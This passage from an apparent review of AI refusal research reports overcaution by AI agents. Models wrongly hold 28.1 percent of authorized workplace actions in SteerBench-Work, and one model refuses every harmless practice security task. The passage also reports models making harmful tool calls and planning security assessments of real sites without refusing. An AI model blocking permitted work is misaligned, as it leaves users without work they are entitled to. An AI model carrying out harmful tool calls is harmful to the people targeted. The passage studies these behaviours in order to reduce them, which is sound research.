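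*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) extends the idea to open models that reason in writing. It identifies the surface features that most influence refusal and suppresses them. It reports better safety and less over-refusal. Its feature selection is coarse and can miss a cue that spans several words.

### From written refusals to tool calls

None of these three remedies was tested on tool calls, where refusal training has to change what the model does as well as what it says. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. No training example contained a tool call, and the harmful requests in the test were different from those in training.

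Three models made far fewer harmful calls and still made 94.9 to 99.0 percent of the harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before training | Change (points) | Approximate rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | −19.6 | 51% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | −54.8 | 30% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | −61.5 | 28% |

If the models started from the same rates as in the main experiment, which is the assumption behind the last column, more than a quarter of harmful requests still led to a call even in the best case.

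The other four models lost some or all of their ordinary tool use. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls fell to 80.7 percent. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating the symbols that begin a call. For these last three models, a drop in harmful calls would be weak evidence of improved safety.

Training on written refusals can therefore affect tool calls, but not reliably. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings, so better settings might prevent some of the failures. Their test of harmless requests was also easy, since the models only had to summarize a web page. Shayegani and colleagues' image model learned to refuse location requests only from examples of such requests, which suggests training agents directly on when to withhold a tool call. Nawal and colleagues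 recommend comparing that approach with training on written refusals, but haven't yet done so.

Instructions can reduce harmful calls without further training. A safety warning in the system prompt, together with a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, lowered harmful calls from 57.4 to 43.2 percent on average in six of the models. The effect ranged from a drop of 35.8 points in Hermes-3 to a rise of 2.4 in Qwen2.5-7B. Repeating the request after tool use and telling an executor to evaluate its task independently also require no training, but how much they interfere with harmless work is unknown.

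### Judging requests by their consequences

Even with better training examples, developers must still decide what a model should refuse. This is especially hard in computer security because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers judge what a response would accomplish and disregard both the topic and the user's stated purpose. The paper reports that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for identical actions, because the introductions differed.

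Their framework rates each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Offensive contribution | How much of an attack the response would complete |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response would supply |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve security |
| Expected legitimate frequency | How often honest users make such requests |

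For example, checking private code for common security flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing a program that exploits those flaws contributes a meaningful part, and finding targets and running the program against them would nearly complete it. All three requests have the same topic, so a ban on that topic would block the code check too.

The framework estimates harm for a single response, based on how much the response raises an attacker's chance of success and how bad that success would be. Task complexity affects this estimate because help with a simple task adds little to what an attacker could do alone. But the framework adds up benefit across everyone who makes similar requests, so refusing a common and useful request loses a large total benefit even if each user loses little.

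A developer then turns the ratings into a policy. The strictest example allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while more permissive ones weigh all five dimensions. Linder and colleagues don't say which policy is right, since that depends on how much risk an organization accepts.

Developers have good reason to ignore a claimed good purpose, because anyone can write one. They have less reason to ignore a stated bad purpose. Well-meaning users have little reason to say they intend to harm someone, so such a statement is evidence of bad intent, and a policy that ignores it may help people who have admitted what they want. A developer could avoid this by letting stated intentions count against a request but never in its favor.

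Someone also has to assign the framework's ratings, because Linder and colleagues have no automatic method. They relied on security experts, who sometimes disagreed. They didn't train or test a model on the resulting policies. Because requests are judged one at a time, the framework can also miss an attack spread across several requests that each contribute little.

### What security agents refuse

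Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, want an agent to consider the target too, by inspecting a system before deciding whether to test its security. Under their framework, the agent should always refuse to test government, healthcare, power and transport systems, and always help with obvious practice systems. For any other system, the decision depends on the context.

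The researchers tested eight models in three settings. The first used harmless practice servers that appeared under the addresses of real websites. The second used real websites in the four protected sectors, to which they had added vulnerable pages. In the third, agents only had to plan a security assessment of an unmodified site.

| Refusal rate | Practice server, real address | Real site with added page | Plan for an unmodified site |
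|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every harmless practice task and none of the tasks on real sites, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues want. The target may not explain the whole difference, because the instructions also appear to have differed between the settings. According to the conference abstract of *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, six of the eight models never refused to look for weaknesses in real systems, but the full paper reports refusal rates of up to 5 percent for those six.

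Only 18 of 800 runs on the real sites with added pages showed the desired behavior, which was to examine the site, recognize that it was in real use and then refuse. When asked in the planning tasks, the models identified the site as real 44 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model, but they almost never refused.

It is debatable whether those low refusal rates are failures. A hospital needs people to test its website, and planning an assessment is ordinary work for a security team. An agent following the rule that Jones and colleagues propose would refuse both that team and an attacker, while one following Linder and colleagues' framework might help if the defensive benefit were high enough.

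Both teams recognize that a model usually can't verify who the user is or whether the owner has given permission. Documents don't settle the matter because people can forge them. Jones and colleagues write that there is no consensus on what models should refuse in this field. Linder and colleagues discuss a possible compromise, giving verified professionals access to more capabilities than anonymous users. This moves the identity check outside the conversation, but a verified user can still misuse the access.

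### The cost of blocking authorized work

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) measured both kinds of error on workplace decisions. Each of its 106 scenarios describes an action an agent is about to take, such as sending a payment, and the available evidence. The model decides whether to proceed or hold. Asking a question or requesting approval counts as a hold, so this measure is broader than refusal.

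Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1 percent of authorized actions (471 of 1,677) and wrongly allowed 1.0 percent of unsafe ones (15 of 1,500). These pooled rates give a d' of about 2.9, which means the models distinguish authorized from unsafe actions well, and a criterion of −0.9, which means they hold actions on fairly weak evidence.

Some scenarios come from well-known incidents, and 13 keep the situation similar but reverse the evidence. In one original, an agent is about to issue debt notices to 12,400 people although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. In the reversed version, the agent has a single notice to send and signed checks confirm that it is lawful, but 24 combinations still held it. Overall, the models were right on 98.5 percent of the incidents and 63.8 percent of the reversed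 versions.

The direction of the imbalance is clear, but its size depends heavily on how people label the scenarios. The gap of almost 35 points shrinks to about 4 when the majority view of three human raters replaces the benchmark owners' labels, so it does not firmly show that models react to a familiar-looking danger and ignore the evidence that resolves it. Under the raters' labels, the overall rate of wrongly held work rises to 41.1 percent, but it falls to 19.4 percent without 17 scenarios in which the software had automatically added a risk warning.

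The instructions may also have encouraged caution. They told the models to ask a human when an action was risky, and listed "external", "sensitive" and "costly" among the signs of risk. A lawful debt notice is arguably all three, so a model that held one back may have been following its instructions.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce wrongful holds. It lowered the rate from 80.4 to 44.6 percent in GPT-5.4-nano but raised it from 14.3 to 30.4 percent in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off had the lowest rate, 10.7 percent.

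The 1.0 percent rate of unsafe approvals in SteerBench-Work is a poor estimate of how often agents act unsafely, because the model is given the relevant evidence and only has to decide. The results for working agents look far worse. The overcautious errors do have a parallel among working agents, since some proprietary models in SEAM left many of the benign twins unfinished.

Holding authorized actions is a bigger problem when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions are unsafe. At the benchmark's rates, a model would stop nearly all 10, but it would also hold about 278 of the 990 authorized ones. If a hold only means a quick question, a company might accept that rate for large payments but not for routine e-mails. Frequent questions also make it harder for people to review each one carefully. Serdar and Mertayak cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding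 agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission requests.
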